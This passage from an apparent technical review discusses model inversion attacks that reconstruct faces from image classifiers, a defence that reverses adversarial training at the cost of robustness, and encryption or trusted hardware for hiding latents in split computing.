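Torp and colleagues also trained a network after deleting 97.8% of the pixels from every training picture. The attack still succeeded 59.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% against an undefended network of similar accuracy trained on whole pictures. The attacker can't have recovered the deleted pixels from the network, which never received them. The remaining 2.2% were evidently enough for the network to learn what distinguishes each person, and the attacker's image generator supplied the rest of the face.

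An attacker can try to reconstruct a person's likeness by searching for an image that the classifier confidently identifies as that person. One argument is that privacy against this attack depends on which features the classifier uses. Some patterns predict the label well but are too faint for people to see. They are also fragile, so an attacker can change a picture imperceptibly and make the classifier give a wrong answer. A classifier that relies on such patterns can be very confident in an image that doesn't look like the person, so the search no longer produces a likeness.

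To test this, they reversed adversarial training, the usual method for making classifiers robust. Suppose that a tiny change δ makes the network mistake a picture of Anna for Ben. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to keep answering "Anna". The new method teaches it to answer "Ben", by minimising

L(x, Anna) + λ L(x + δ, Ben),

so the network learns to treat the faint pattern as a genuine sign of Ben. They trained ten ResNet-152 networks, half of them with the extra term. Attack success was 84% without it and 6.5% with it.

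However, such a classifier is easier to fool. Among the older defences, each percentage-point drop in attack success came with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of accuracy on altered pictures, depending on the size of the alteration. The network defended with TL-DMI had 0% accuracy when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.05% of its range (an eighth of one brightness level), compared with 89.9% for the undefended network.

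Torp and colleagues did not test feature inversion, and these results may not carry over to it. Training-data inversion depends on which features the classifier uses, whereas a latent contains everything the encoder transmitted, including what the classifier ignores. A classifier could rely on invisible patterns while its latent still contained the outline and colours of the face, and a decoder trained on pairs of latents and pictures could use these to reconstruct the picture. An encoder that responds strongly to tiny changes may even transmit more fine detail.

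The finding about HSIC doesn't easily extend to mutual information either. The data processing inequality limits every feature inversion attack, so a defence that lowered I(X;Z) itself far enough would protect the photograph, even if lowering a proxy such as HSIC would not.

### Hiding the latent instead

Encryption and secure hardware hide the latent from the server's operator. Homomorphic encryption lets a server run the remaining layers on an encrypted latent, and secure multiparty computation divides the work between parties that each hold a share of the data that is meaningless on its own. Leggio and colleagues note that such methods give strong guarantees, but they add a lot of overhead. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor meant to be unreadable to the operator, but the user has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. None of these methods removes information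 from the latent, so anyone who gets the key or breaks into the sealed area can run the same attacks as on an unprotected one.
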